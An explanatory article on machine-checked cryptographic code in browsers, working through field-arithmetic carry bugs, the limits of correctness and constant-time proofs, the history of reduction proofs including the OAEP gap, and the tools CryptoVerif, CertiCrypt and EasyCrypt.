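# Machine-checked cryptographic code in web browsers: from paper proofs to Firefox, Chrome and Linux

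## What a browser's cryptographic code does and what a machine-checked proof of it shows

Machine-checked cryptographic code is software for encryption, key exchange or digital signatures that comes with a mathematical proof of its correctness, which a computer has checked step by step. It grew out of program verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software does what it should, and the security proofs that cryptographers began writing on paper in the 1980s, which concern a scheme's design rather than its code. Firefox began running machine-checked code in 2017, Chrome and the Linux kernel followed soon afterwards, and a large share of the world's web traffic now depends on it. The proofs cover less than the word "verified" suggests, and understanding their limits requires a rough idea of what the code does.

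When a browser opens a page whose address begins with https, it first performs a handshake with the server, following a set of rules called Transport Layer Security (TLS). The current standard, Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, is designed to prevent eavesdropping, tampering and message forgery. In the handshake it defines, the two machines agree on a protocol version, choose algorithms and establish shared secret keys, and either may prove its identity to the other. Chlipala (2022), in *Fiat Cryptography*, divides the work into three parts. A key exchange gives both sides a shared secret, a digital signature shows that the genuine server helped to choose it, and symmetric encryption, in which both sides use the same key, protects the data.

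A primitive is a basic cryptographic algorithm, such as a hash function, a cipher or a key exchange. A protocol is the exchange of messages that combines primitives into a secure connection. The web uses the protocol TLS. A program is the code that implements primitives and protocols on a particular machine, and one primitive can have many programs. OpenSSL, a widely used open-source library, holds dozens of implementations of each algorithm in TLS 1.3, mostly in assembly language that experts have hand-tuned for one type of processor (Polubelova, 2022, *Building a Formally Verified High-Performance Multi-Platform Cryptographic Library in F∗*). Firefox has its own library, NSS, and Chrome has BoringSSL, which Google derived from OpenSSL.

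### How a program loses a carry

Many of the worst bugs in these libraries are in field arithmetic, the addition and multiplication of very large numbers modulo a prime (keeping only the remainder after division by the prime). Elliptic-curve cryptography consists largely of such arithmetic. In an elliptic-curve key exchange, each side multiplies a publicly known point on the curve by its own secret number and sends the result to the other. Each side then multiplies the point it received by its own secret number. Both get the same point because the order of the two multiplications doesn't matter. For Curve25519, a curve published in 2006, multiplying a point by a secret number takes thousands of multiplications modulo the prime 2^255 − 19.

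Processors work on words of 32 or 64 bits, so a program has to split a 255-bit number into pieces, called limbs. *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind Chrome's verified arithmetic, gives the usual split as five limbs of 51 bits on a 64-bit machine, or ten limbs that alternate between 26 and 25 bits on a 32-bit one.

A small prime is enough to show the procedure. Take 1021, which is 2^10 − 3, and limbs of 5 bits. Each limb then holds a number from 0 to 31, and the upper limb counts in units of 32. So 100 is 4 + 32·3, and 77 is 13 + 32·2. Multiplying limb by limb, as in school multiplication, gives:

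- 4·13 = 52 ones
- 4·2 + 3·13 = 47 thirty-twos
- 3·2 = 6 lots of 1024

The program has no third limb for the 1024s, so it converts them to ones. Since 1024 leaves a remainder of 3 on division by 1021, the six 1024s count as 18 ones, which brings the ones to 52 + 18 = 70. Curve25519 works the same way, with 2^255 counting as 19. The trick needs no division, which is one reason cryptographers like primes just below a power of two. The limbs now hold 70 and 47, both too large for 5 bits, so the program has to carry.

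| Step | Ones | Thirty-twos | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| After multiplication | 70 | 47 | 1574 |
| Carry 2 from the ones to the thirty-twos | 6 | 49 | 1574 |
| Carry 1 out of the top, where it counts as 3 ones | 9 | 17 | 553 |
| The same, but with the first carry lost | 9 | 15 | 489 |

The right answer is 553, since 100·77 = 7700 = 7·1021 + 553. If the program loses one carry, it returns 489. The program doesn't crash, and 489 is also a member of the field, so only someone who already knew the answer could notice the error.

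A handful of tests would expose that mistake, because most multiplications need a carry at that point. Carries that are rarely needed are more dangerous, because tests are likely to miss them. For example, adding 991 and 191 in the same system gives limbs of 62 and 35. A round of carrying leaves 30 and 4, with one 1024 over. That 1024 counts as 3 ones, which raises the lowest limb from 30 to 33, so it needs another carry. The limbs are then 1 and 5, which represent the correct result, 161. A programmer who assumed one round was enough and cut the lowest limb back to 5 bits would get 129. In this toy field, the error occurs when the lowest limb is 29, 30 or 31 before the 3 is added, which is 3 cases in 32. With 51-bit limbs and the prime 2^255 − 19, it occurs in 19 cases out of 2^51, or about one in 120 trillion of the sums that run past 2^255.

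Real bugs have produced errors both more and less often than this. *Squeezing A Key Through A Carry Bit* (Valsorda, 2018) describes a subtraction routine for P-256, another very common curve, that gave a wrong result for about one in four billion (2^32) random pairs of inputs. *Hard-to-Find Bugs in Public-Key Cryptographic Software* (Steinbach, Großschädl and Rønne) cites a carry bug that stayed in OpenSSL's code for squaring large numbers for ten years. It occurred with probability 2^-64 on 32-bit machines and 2^-128 on 64-bit ones. A computer running a billion random tests a second would need nearly 600 years, on average, to find the bug on a 32-bit machine.

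In a 2019 talk, Erbsen and colleagues gave an example from OpenSSL's code for P-256, where comments wrongly stated that certain sums could not overflow. The first fix was also wrong. The developer defended the next one as "good for ~6B random tests" and concluded that no easily found bugs remained. That many tests would still miss a bug as frequent as Valsorda's about one time in four.

Even an error this rare can do harm, because attackers choose their inputs instead of sending random ones. In a key exchange, the other party supplies one of the two numbers in the calculation and can choose one that makes the code lose the carry. A wrong answer that depends on the secret key then reveals something about the key, and Valsorda builds an attack that recovers the whole key from such answers. Better testing helps. Steinbach and colleagues recommend random inputs that cluster around the awkward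 boundaries, together with collections of inputs that have broken other libraries. But the collections catch only known kinds of bug, and according to Cryptopals, a set of cryptography exercises, carry bugs depend so much on the individual program that standard test inputs rarely find them.

### What a proof covers

A proof can cover every input at once. It starts from a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what a program should compute. For multiplication in the toy field, the specification is one line: given a and b, return the remainder when a·b is divided by 1021. A program is functionally correct if its output matches the specification exactly for every permitted input.

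A proof of functional correctness covers only permitted inputs. Polubelova illustrates this with the specification "x + 1" and two programs that work on 32-bit numbers. The first accepts only inputs for which x + 1 still fits into 32 bits, and it is functionally correct. The second accepts every 32-bit number and returns 0 for 2^32 − 1, so it doesn't meet this specification, though it would be correct for "x + 1 modulo 2^32". Callers of the first program must make sure they never pass it 2^32 − 1, because the proof gives no assurance about what happens if they do.

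A finite proof can cover 2^255 inputs mostly by using algebra. The rule that 1024 counts as 3 is a case of the general rule that a + s·b equals a + c·b modulo s − c. Erbsen and colleagues prove it by rewriting a + s·b as (a + c·b) + b·(s − c). The last term is a multiple of the modulus, so it drops out for any a and b. Carrying has an equally short justification, since taking 32 from one limb and adding 1 to the next leaves the value unchanged. The proof also bounds the size of the limbs. If every limb in the toy field starts at 31 or less, the limbs after multiplication cannot exceed 31·31 + 3·31·31 = 3844, so they fit in a 12-bit word, which holds numbers up to 4095. If a program omits a necessary carry, the proof fails at one of these steps, whether the carry matters once in eleven additions or once in 2^128.

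Two kinds of software do the checking. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Coq (now called Rocq), checks each step of a formal proof that somebody has written. An SMT solver, such as Z3, takes a logical or arithmetic statement and searches for a proof automatically. Solvers save a great deal of labour, but Barbosa, Barthe and colleagues warn in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a 2021 survey, that they can struggle with large-number arithmetic. Many tools therefore let people write the hard parts of a proof and leave the routine parts to a solver.

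The trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to hold of the running program: the specification, the proof checker, the compilers and the model of the hardware. For Chrome's arithmetic, Erbsen and colleagues list Coq, the ordinary C compiler and its companion tools, and a small program that prints the result as C code. Specifications deserve particular suspicion. If someone had typed 1019, which is also a prime, instead of 1021, the proof assistant would have accepted a proof about the wrong field. The verification boundary separates code that machine-checked proofs cover from code that people trust without them, which includes most of a browser.

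### Three separate questions

Barbosa and colleagues organise the field around three questions: whether the design is secure, whether the code is correct, and whether the running program leaks secrets.

Whether a design is secure is a mathematical question that arises before anyone writes code. Cryptographers usually answer it with a security reduction, a proof that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve a problem believed to be hard. Such a proof holds only against the kind of attacker it describes, and it can also be wrong. Cryptographers believed for years that the encryption standard AES-OCB2 was secure, until researchers found attacks on the design that would work even against a correct implementation.

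A proof about the code takes the design as given and shows functional correctness, meaning that the code computes what the design specifies. It usually also covers memory safety, meaning that the program never reads or writes memory it should not touch, such as past the end of an array. Most cryptographic code is written in C and assembly, which do not enforce memory safety. The Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL showed that a memory error can expose secrets even when the cryptography has no fault.

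A program can return the right answer and still leak secrets through its running time. Suppose the toy program ends with the instruction "if the result is 1021 or more, subtract 1021". The subtraction takes time, so anyone who can time the program precisely enough learns something about the result. Constant-time code avoids this because its branches, memory accesses and variable-time instructions do not depend on secrets. It might subtract every time and then select the right value without branching. Barbosa and colleagues call the name "a bit of a misnomer", since the running time may still vary with public information such as message length.

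A proof that code is constant-time relies on a leakage model, which lists what an attacker can observe. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) describes the usual model, in which each branch reveals its condition and each memory access reveals its address. Some versions add the sizes of the numbers used in variable-time instructions. The proof shows that these observations do not depend on the secrets, but it does not cover leaks missing from the model. The Spectre attacks exposed such leaks in processors that guess which instructions come next and run them early. Common compilers can also introduce leaks, because, as Barthe notes, they sometimes add secret-dependent branches to code that had none.

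A proof that settles one of these questions leaves the other two open. A program that always returned the wrong answer 489 for 100·77 would pass every constant-time check if it always took the same time. Steinbach and colleagues stress that code can also be entirely correct and still leak a key through its timing. Their best-known example doesn't fit neatly under any of the three questions. Sony signed PlayStation 3 software using a number that should have been fresh and random each time, but reused the same one. Every signature was valid, but two of them were enough to calculate the company's private signing key. A proof that the signing routine matched its specification would still have held, provided the specification treated the random number as an input.

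Showing that a program is as secure as its design requires several connected proofs. Barbosa and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Almeida and others, give four conditions. The design must be provably secure, a simple reference program must implement it correctly, and the fast program must return the same results as the reference program and not leak through side channels such as timing. Their survey lists 22 verified implementations or groups of implementations from 2014 to 2019. Only one, a program for the core of the hash function SHA-3, was fast and had machine-checked proofs connecting all four guarantees. The verified code in Firefox and Chrome did not meet that standard.

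## 1982–2005: Security proofs on paper and the errors found in them

In 1982 nobody knew how to break RSA, the best-known public-key encryption scheme, but nobody had proved that it kept messages secret either. RSA relied on a trapdoor function, which anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret can undo. Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, pointed out that a function that is hard to undo for random numbers might be easy to undo for English sentences. They also pointed out that an eavesdropper who can't recover a whole message might still work out part of it. Learning the colour of a card, for example, would ruin a card game played over the telephone. If the message is probably "yes" or "no", the eavesdropper can encrypt both words with the public key and see which result matches the intercepted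 message.

Their remedy was to toss coins during encryption, so that each message has many possible ciphertexts. The public key is a number n, the product of two secret primes, and a suitable number y that is not a square modulo n. To send a 0, the sender squares a random number modulo n. To send a 1, the sender also multiplies the square by y. With n = 21 and y = 5, a 0 becomes 1, 4 or 16, and a 1 becomes 5, 17 or 20. The receiver knows that 21 = 3·7 and divides the ciphertext by 3. A remainder of 1 means 0, and a remainder of 2 means 1. An eavesdropper who doesn't know the factors has to tell squares from non-squares, a problem that Gauss discussed in 1801 and for which nobody had found an efficient method.

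Goldwasser and Micali also defined what an attacker must not achieve. If a yes-or-no fact about the message holds with probability p, where p is at least one half, anyone can guess "yes" without seeing the ciphertext and be right with probability p. An attacker has an advantage of ε if seeing the ciphertext lets it guess correctly with probability greater than p + ε. They then gave a security reduction, a proof that any attacker with a non-negligible advantage would provide an efficient way to tell squares from non-squares.

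The journal version, Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, presents the definition as a set of games and adds a simpler test. A "message-finder" looks for two messages whose encryptions a "line-tapper" can tell apart. If no efficient pair of this kind succeeds, the ciphertext hides every partial fact about the message. Cryptographers later settled on a version of this test with one attacker, who plays against a challenger:

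1. The challenger generates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker chooses two messages, m0 and m1.
3. The challenger tosses a fair coin b and gives the attacker an encryption of m0 or m1 accordingly.
4. The attacker guesses b.

The attacker's advantage is how far the probability of a correct guess is from 1/2. Cryptographers call this kind of attack a chosen-plaintext attack because the attacker chooses the messages.

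A typical theorem, as Barthe, Grégoire and Zanella-Béguelin (2012), in *Computer-Aided Cryptographic Proofs*, put it, starts from any attacker A against the scheme and produces an algorithm B against the hard problem. If A succeeds with high probability in time t, then B succeeds with high probability in a time t′ that depends on t. In symbols, the bound usually looks like this:

advantage of A ≤ advantage of B + a small error term

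The error term covers lucky guesses. The theorem is conditional, since B might exist, and it matters in practice only if B is not much slower or less successful than A. Barbosa and colleagues distinguish concrete and asymptotic statements of such results. A concrete statement gives numbers t and ε such that no attacker running for time t succeeds with probability above ε. An asymptotic statement establishes only that the probability becomes negligible as the keys grow.

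### A complete proof for ElGamal encryption

*Sequences of Games* (Shoup, 2004) gives a proof about ElGamal encryption that is short enough to follow in full. ElGamal relies on the same property as the key exchange in a browser's handshake, which is that two parties can apply their secrets in either order and get the same result. The scheme works in a group of prime order q, whose elements are all powers of one element g. A small example is the eleven powers of 2 modulo 23, which are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12, 13, 16 and 18.

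The receiver picks a secret x and publishes h = g^x. To encrypt a message m from the group, the sender picks a random y, computes the mask k = h^y, and sends u = g^y and v = k·m. Since k equals g^(xy), the receiver can compute it as u^x and divide v by it to recover m. In the toy group, let x = 3 and y = 5. Then h = 8, u = 9 and k = 16, so the message m = 3 gives v = 48, which is 2 modulo 23. The receiver computes 9^3 = 16 and divides 2 by 16 modulo 23 to get 3.

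The hard problem is decisional Diffie–Hellman (DDH). An algorithm D receives g^x, g^y and a third element, which is either g^(xy) or g^z for an unrelated random z, and outputs 1 or 0. Its advantage is the difference between the probabilities that it outputs 1 in the two cases. The DDH assumption is that every efficient algorithm has a negligible advantage.

Game 0 is the attack game above, played with ElGamal. Let S0 be the event that the attacker guesses b correctly.

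Game 1 is the same except that the challenger uses the mask k = g^z, with a fresh random z, instead of g^(xy). The receiver could no longer decrypt, but the game involves no decryption. Let S1 be the event that the attacker guesses correctly in Game 1.

In Game 1 the attacker guesses b correctly with probability exactly 1/2, because the ciphertext contains no information about b. The attacker chose m0 and m1 before the mask was used, so the mask is independent of them and equally likely to be any element of the group. For any message m and any v, exactly one mask turns m into v. In the toy group, for example, v = 2 is equally likely for each of the eleven messages.

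It remains to show that the attacker can hardly tell the two games apart. Build D as follows. It takes its three inputs as h, u and k, gives h to the attacker as the public key, and receives m0 and m1. It tosses the coin b, hands over u and k·m0 or k·m1, and outputs 1 if the attacker guesses b. When k is g^(xy), the attacker is playing Game 0, so D outputs 1 with probability Pr[S0]. When k is random, the attacker is playing Game 1, so D outputs 1 with probability Pr[S1]. The difference between the two is D's advantage by definition. Since Pr[S1] = 1/2,

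|Pr[S0] − 1/2| = the DDH advantage of D

An attacker who guessed right 60% of the time would give D an advantage of 0.1. D runs the attacker only once and does little other work, so it gains this advantage in about the same time as the attacker takes.

The theorem assumes that attackers who see a ciphertext can't get other ciphertexts decrypted. Attackers who can do so can easily break ElGamal. In the toy example, an attacker who doubles v sends the pair 9 and 4, which decrypts to 6, twice the secret message. Real servers sometimes give attackers this kind of help. According to Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues, in *RSA–OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption*, learning whether a ciphertext was valid had been enough to break PKCS #1 v1.5, an earlier standard for RSA encryption.

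### The missing step in the proof of OAEP

Cryptographers therefore came to demand security against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack, in which the attacker may ask for the decryption of any ciphertext except the target, both before and after receiving the target. In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published OAEP, an efficient way of preparing a message for RSA or any other trapdoor permutation (a trapdoor function that only shuffles its inputs). It became the industry standard for RSA encryption, partly because people believed that Bellare and Rogaway had proved it secure against such attacks. Shoup's *OAEP Reconsidered* showed in 2001 that no such proof existed.

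OAEP uses two hash functions, G and H. The sender adds a block of zeros to the message x, picks a random string r, and computes

s = (x followed by zeros) ⊕ G(r)

t = r ⊕ H(s)

where ⊕ flips the bits of one string wherever the other has a 1. The ciphertext is f(s, t), where f is the trapdoor permutation. The receiver undoes these steps and rejects the ciphertext if the zeros don't reappear. The proof treats G and H as perfectly random functions that everyone, including the attacker, has to query. Cryptographers call this idealisation the random oracle model.

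A reduction has to turn a successful attacker into a method for inverting f. It must answer the attacker's decryption requests without the private key, because anyone with the key can already invert f. Bellare and Rogaway's reduction searches the attacker's hash queries for a pair that reproduces the ciphertext. If it finds one, it can read off the message. Otherwise it rejects the ciphertext, because without the right queries the zeros would appear only by chance.

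The argument does not account for the queries behind the target ciphertext, which the challenger made using a random string r* that the attacker never saw. The attacker might be able to construct a different ciphertext that uses the same r*. The zeros would then reappear even though the attacker had never queried G at r*, so the real receiver would accept a ciphertext that the reduction rejects. Giving the reduction r* and the matching s* doesn't help, because they determine the answer it is supposed to extract from the attacker.

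In Shoup's version of such an attack, the attacker flips chosen bits in the message part of s, then adjusts t to cancel the change in H(s), so that r stays the same. The new ciphertext decrypts to the original message with the chosen bits flipped, and the attacker flips them back. This requires a permutation that lets an outsider make these changes without inverting it. Nobody knew whether one existed, but Shoup proved that it does in an artificial setting where all parties can consult a special oracle. This ruled out any standard proof that treats the permutation and the attacker as black boxes.

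The 1994 paper did contain a valid proof that OAEP has a property called plaintext awareness. That property implies security against a "lunchtime" attack, in which decryption requests stop once the target ciphertext arrives. The paper claimed, without proof, that it also implied security against chosen-ciphertext attack, but did not make clear which kind. In 1998 Bellare, Rogaway and two colleagues defined a stronger version of plaintext awareness and proved that it implies adaptive security. Nobody proved that OAEP has the stronger property, so the two results together did not establish its adaptive security.

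RSA-OAEP could still be proved secure in the random oracle model. Shoup did so for public exponent 3, and Fujisaki and colleagues extended the result to every exponent. In their reduction, running the attacker once recovers only s, which is part of the value needed to invert a general permutation. For RSA, running the attacker again on a disguised copy of the same problem gives an equation from which the rest can be computed. Because the security of RSA-OAEP depends on the algebra of RSA, Shoup described it as arising "essentially by accident, rather than by design". A machine-checked proof came later.

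If an attacker has advantage ε, the reduction in the repaired proof solves the RSA problem with probability of only about ε²/4, so an attacker with an advantage of one in a thousand yields a success probability of about one in four million. The reduction's running time also grows with the square of the number of hash queries. Boldyreva notes in *Strengthening Security of RSA-OAEP* that the guaranteed security is therefore not very high for practical key sizes.

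### Automatic proofs with perfect encryption

Researchers in formal methods, who use logic to analyse programs and systems, had meanwhile taken a different approach. In 1983 Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao published a model that treats encryption as a perfect black box. Messages are symbolic expressions, and the attacker can combine them only by fixed rules. One such rule is that decrypting Enc(m, k) with the key k gives the message m. An attacker who has intercepted Enc(m, k1) and Enc(k1, k2) can derive k1 and then m if they know k2, but can derive neither without it.

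A computer can search such derivations, including those that mix messages from many runs of a protocol. This makes the symbolic model good at finding logical flaws in complicated protocols, where people easily overlook a combination of messages. Some protocols are safe for a certain number of runs but fail when there are more. The better tools can prove that no attack exists for any number of runs.

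The simplicity that makes the search possible also makes the model miss some attacks. Barbosa and colleagues point out that keys in this model are indivisible, so an attacker who knows half the bits of a key is no better off than one who knows none. In the computational model, which Goldwasser and Micali's definitions use, messages are strings of bits, attackers are arbitrary efficient algorithms, and knowing part of a key makes decryption easier. The symbolic attacker can also use only the algebraic rules that someone has written into the model. If the decryption rule is the only one, the model misses the doubling attack on ElGamal. As late as 2006, Blanchet and Pointcheval wrote in *Automated Security Proofs with Sequences of Games* that automatic proofs of protocols had been confined to the Dolev–Yao model, while proofs by reduction were still done by hand.

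### The case for a proof checker

In a 2004 tutorial, Shoup tried to make manual proofs easier to check. He warned that without some organising method, they might become "so messy, complicated, and subtle as to be nearly impossible to verify". He recommended making many small changes between games, each justified in one of three ways. Some changes, such as the one in the ElGamal proof, are acceptable because anyone who noticed them could solve a hard problem. Others matter only if some unlikely event occurs, and the probability of that event limits the difference between the games. The rest rewrite a calculation in an equivalent form.

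Shoup had already used this method for OAEP+, a modified scheme that replaces the block of zeros with a hash of r and x. In the first step of that proof, the decryption service begins to reject every ciphertext whose hash the attacker hasn't queried. The attacker can notice this change only by guessing a hash value. If that value has 128 bits, a trillion requests give a chance of less than one in 10^26. Five such changes lead to a game in which the attacker can only guess at random, and the sum of the small probabilities gives the final bound.

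Even careful authors make mistakes. The ElGamal proof in Shoup's tutorial refers at one point to "Game 2", although it has only Games 0 and 1. Human readers easily correct this for themselves, but reading so forgivingly also lets more serious errors go unnoticed.

Bellare and Rogaway went further in *The Security of Triple Encryption and a Framework for Code-Based Game-Playing Proofs* and wrote the games as programs. If two programs differ only in what they do after setting a flag named "bad", an attacker's ability to tell them apart is at most the probability that the flag gets set. They used this method to settle a long-standing question about triple encryption. In an idealised model with the key and block sizes of the old DES cipher, an attacker needs about 2^78 queries to defeat triple encryption, compared with about 2^55 for single encryption.

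They also warned that "many proofs in cryptography have become essentially unverifiable" and that the field might be approaching "a crisis of rigor", which Zanella, Barthe and colleagues (2009) later quoted in a talk on mechanising such proofs. Halevi (2005) likewise wrote in *A plausible approach to computer-aided cryptographic proofs*, "We generate more proofs than we carefully verify". As a result, some published proofs were wrong.

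Halevi proposed an automated tool to help people write and verify game-based proofs. Bellare and Rogaway agreed, and said that the prospect of such tools was one reason they wrote games as code. A computer can check whether two programs are identical until a flag changes by comparing their text, without any cryptographic reasoning, though a cryptographer would still have to choose the games.

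## 2005–2015: Computers check the proofs, from CryptoVerif and EasyCrypt to the first verified programs

Under Halevi's plan, the cryptographer would choose the games. In November of the same year, *A Computationally Sound Mechanized Prover for Security Protocols* (Blanchet, 2005) presented CryptoVerif, a program that finds most of the games itself.

Other researchers pursued automatic proofs indirectly, by proving a protocol secure in the Dolev–Yao model, where automation already worked, and then applying a theorem that carries such results over to the computational model. Martín Abadi and Phillip Rogaway had proved the first theorem of this kind, but all such theorems have restrictions. Blanchet (2023), in *CryptoVerif*, notes that the primitives must have unusually strong properties and that protocols must avoid key cycles, in which keys encrypt one another in a loop. CryptoVerif works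 directly in the computational model.

### How CryptoVerif gets from one game to the next

A CryptoVerif user supplies a model of the protocol, the property to prove and the security assumptions about the primitives. Each assumption is an equivalence L ≈p R between two small programs, meaning an attacker can tell them apart with probability at most p. Wherever a game contains the computations in L, CryptoVerif can replace them with those in R and add p to a running total.

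Blanchet (2009), in *CryptoVerif*, a talk about the tool, works through a small example. Alice and Bob share two secret keys. One is for encryption and the other is for a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that only someone with the key can compute. Alice picks a fresh key, encrypts it, tags the ciphertext and sends both. Bob checks the tag, decrypts the ciphertext and stores the result. They can do this n times, and the attacker controls the delivery of every message. The aim is to show that the attacker can't distinguish a key that Bob has stored from a random number. CryptoVerif proceeds as follows:

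1. It replaces the variable that holds the MAC key with its definition, so that the game matches the left side of the MAC assumption. This changes no probabilities.
2. It applies the MAC assumption. Bob now also looks through a list of all the ciphertexts that Alice has tagged, and rejects anything that isn't on it. An attacker can notice this only by forging a tag, which happens with probability at most p_MAC.
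3. It simplifies the game. Every ciphertext that Bob accepts is now one of Alice's, so decrypting it must give the key that Alice encrypted. Bob can copy that key from Alice without decrypting anything.
4. It applies the encryption assumption, which allows no decryption and so didn't fit the game before. Alice now encrypts a string of zeros instead of her fresh key. An attacker can notice this with probability at most p_enc.

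No message in the final game depends on the fresh keys, so the attacker's advantage there is zero. The advantage in the real protocol is therefore at most p_MAC + p_enc. Both terms depend on the number of runs. For example, with ideal 128-bit tags, the probability that at least one of n forgery attempts succeeds is at most n/2^128.

CryptoVerif proves the secrecy of any single key that Bob stores, but not of all of them together. An attacker can deliver the same message to Bob twice, and Bob then stores the same key twice. Each key looks random on its own, but the two together don't look like independent random numbers.

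In proofs on paper, cryptographers use lists like the one in step 2 and add instructions to fill them. Those instructions would be hard to generate automatically. In CryptoVerif's language, every variable is an array with one cell for each run of the protocol, so the list already exists and Bob's check becomes a search through an array.

CryptoVerif finds the order of the proof steps by trial and error. When an assumption doesn't fit the current game, the tool identifies the obstacle, such as a key hidden in a variable, rewrites the game to remove it, and tries again. In harder proofs, the user can specify which assumption to apply next and to which key, and leave the rewriting to the tool. These hints help most with public-key protocols, where several assumptions may fit but only one leads to a proof. A bad hint can waste time but can't produce a false theorem, as long as CryptoVerif itself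 has no bugs.

By 2009 Blanchet had tried CryptoVerif on a collection of textbook protocols, in both their original and corrected versions. Proofs took five seconds on average and 35 at most, on a laptop processor of the time. Some public-key protocols needed manual guidance, and in three cases the tool failed to prove something true. One was the Needham–Schroeder shared-key protocol, in which a party answers a random challenge by sending back the number minus one. The proof depends on the fact that one random number almost never equals another minus one, which is obvious to a person but which CryptoVerif couldn't derive.

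Blanchet and Pointcheval extended the method from protocols to primitives, and Blanchet and three colleagues applied it to Kerberos, a login protocol for computer networks, in 2008. All these proofs concerned designs, but by 2009 researchers at Microsoft and the French institute Inria had begun using CryptoVerif to verify programs, including one for TLS.

### Two programs side by side

In CertiCrypt, which Barthe, Grégoire and Zanella-Béguelin published in 2009, the user writes every game, and the proof assistant Coq checks every step from one game to the next. EasyCrypt, a more convenient tool built on the same foundations, followed in 2011.

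*Automation in Computer-Aided Cryptography* (Barthe, Grégoire and colleagues, 2012) describes those foundations. Both tools express games in pWHILE, a small programming language with loops, conditionals, procedure calls and random sampling. The attacker is a procedure whose body is left unspecified. A proof can't rely on what that body does, so its conclusion holds for every attacker with the right inputs and outputs.

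To justify a step from one game to the next, the tools use probabilistic relational Hoare logic, or pRHL. Ordinary Hoare logic makes statements about one program, of the form "if this condition holds before the program runs, that one holds afterwards". A statement in pRHL concerns two programs, c1 and c2:

c1 ~ c2 : Ψ ⇒ Φ

Ψ relates the memories of the two programs before they run, and Φ relates their memories afterwards. For instance, Ψ might be that both programs start with the same public key, and Φ that both end with the same guess. Because the programs make random choices, each has many possible final memories. The statement holds if the outcomes of c1 can be paired with those of c2, without changing the probabilities on either side, so that every pair satisfies Φ.

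Barthe and colleagues show how such statements lead to the inequalities that a security proof needs. If Φ is "whenever A happens in the first program, B happens in the second", then Pr[A] ≤ Pr[B]. If Φ is "both programs return the same result", then each result has the same probability in both programs. The user can reason about one pair of runs at a time, and the rules of the logic handle the probabilities.

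The rule for random sampling lets the user choose the pairing. Suppose the first program picks k uniformly from a finite set S, and the second picks c uniformly from the same set. Let f be a bijection from S to itself, meaning that every element of S is f(x) for exactly one x. If Ψ guarantees that Φ holds for every x in S when k = x and c = f(x), then

k ←$ S ~ c ←$ S : Ψ ⇒ Φ

where ←$ means "pick uniformly at random from". The rule is sound because f only shuffles the elements of S, so f(k) is as evenly distributed as k.

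This rule settles the central step of the ElGamal proof, where the mask k is random and the attacker receives v = k·m. The first program picks k and computes v = k·m, while the second picks v directly and ignores the message. The user pairs each k with f(k) = k·m. For the eleven powers of 2 modulo 23 and the message m = 3, the pairing is:

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
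| 3·k modulo 23 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 18 | 1 | 4 | 13 | 16 | 2 | 8 |

Every element appears once in the lower row. In general, f is a bijection because dividing by m undoes it. With this pairing, v is the same in both programs, so the attacker receives the same inputs and makes the same guess. In the second program, nothing the attacker sees depends on the coin b, so the program can toss the coin after the attacker has guessed, and the guess is right with probability exactly 1/2.

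In EasyCrypt the script for this step is five lines long. It works with exponents, so f adds the logarithm of the message instead of multiplying by the message. The user provides f and its inverse and chooses which instructions to move. EasyCrypt checks that moving them can't change the result, and an external solver checks the algebra.

If the scheme accepted the message 5, which is not a power of 2 modulo 23, no product k·5 would be in the group, so f would not map the group to itself and the proof would fail. The scheme would also be insecure, because an attacker who submitted the messages 3 and 5 could tell their encryptions apart by testing whether v belongs to the group.

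### Automation against trust

The three tools differ in how much they leave to the user and in how much software a sceptic has to trust.

| | CryptoVerif | CertiCrypt | EasyCrypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the games | Mostly automatic | User | User |
| Proving each step | Mostly automatic | User, in Coq | User, with SMT solvers for routine parts |
| Main strength | Protocols with many messages and cases | Subtle arguments about primitives | Subtle arguments about primitives, with less labour |
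| Trusted base of the proof | CryptoVerif | Coq | EasyCrypt and the solvers |

Barbosa and colleagues judge EasyCrypt closer to proofs on paper than any other available tool. Its users can express almost any argument about games, including many that CryptoVerif couldn't find. But Blanchet points out that a large protocol may need many long games, which become tedious to write by hand.

CertiCrypt has the smallest trusted base, because its logical rules are theorems that Coq has checked. Its users can also build on other people's work in Coq. Barthe cites a proof about a method of hashing into elliptic curves, which used an existing Coq library about the curves. But Barthe and colleagues, including its creators, wrote that CertiCrypt was hard to learn, took a lot of time and required considerable expertise.

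EasyCrypt is easier partly because it offers less assurance. Early versions could convert a finished proof into one that Coq would check in CertiCrypt, but its creators warned in 2012 that the converter might fall behind the tool, and EasyCrypt no longer produces Coq proofs. Its logical rules are built into the program, so a mistake in one of them, or in a solver, could make it accept a false proof. The same is true of CryptoVerif, which has grown to more than 60,000 lines of code.

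### What the checking found

By 2012 Barthe and colleagues had spent six years using CertiCrypt and EasyCrypt to check well-known encryption schemes, signature schemes and hash functions. They had also checked zero-knowledge proofs, in which someone shows that they know a secret without revealing it.

In 2011, Barthe, Grégoire, Yassine Lakhnech and Zanella-Béguelin published a machine-checked proof that OAEP is secure against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attacks, in *Beyond Provable Security Verifiable IND-CCA Security of OAEP*. The proof assumes that nobody can recover even s, the first part of the input, from f(s, t). Fujisaki and colleagues showed that, for RSA, this follows from the usual RSA assumption.

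A crucial step in the proof is to eliminate hash queries that the attacker makes indirectly. Whenever the attacker asks for a decryption, the receiver has to query G and H to answer, and the proof must remove these queries before the reduction can work without the private key. The new proof corrected minor slips in the published repairs but confirmed their main result. Anyone can recheck the new proof by running a small proof checker.

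Barthe and colleagues found another slip in the published proof for NMAC, which turns a MAC for short messages of fixed length into one for messages of any length. NMAC hashes the message with one key and tags the result with another. Anyone who forges an NMAC tag has therefore either forged a tag for the short MAC or found two messages with the same hash. To identify those two messages, the reduction must hash the forged message as well as the q messages for which the attacker requested tags. This takes q + 1 hash computations, but the published theorem allowed for only q.

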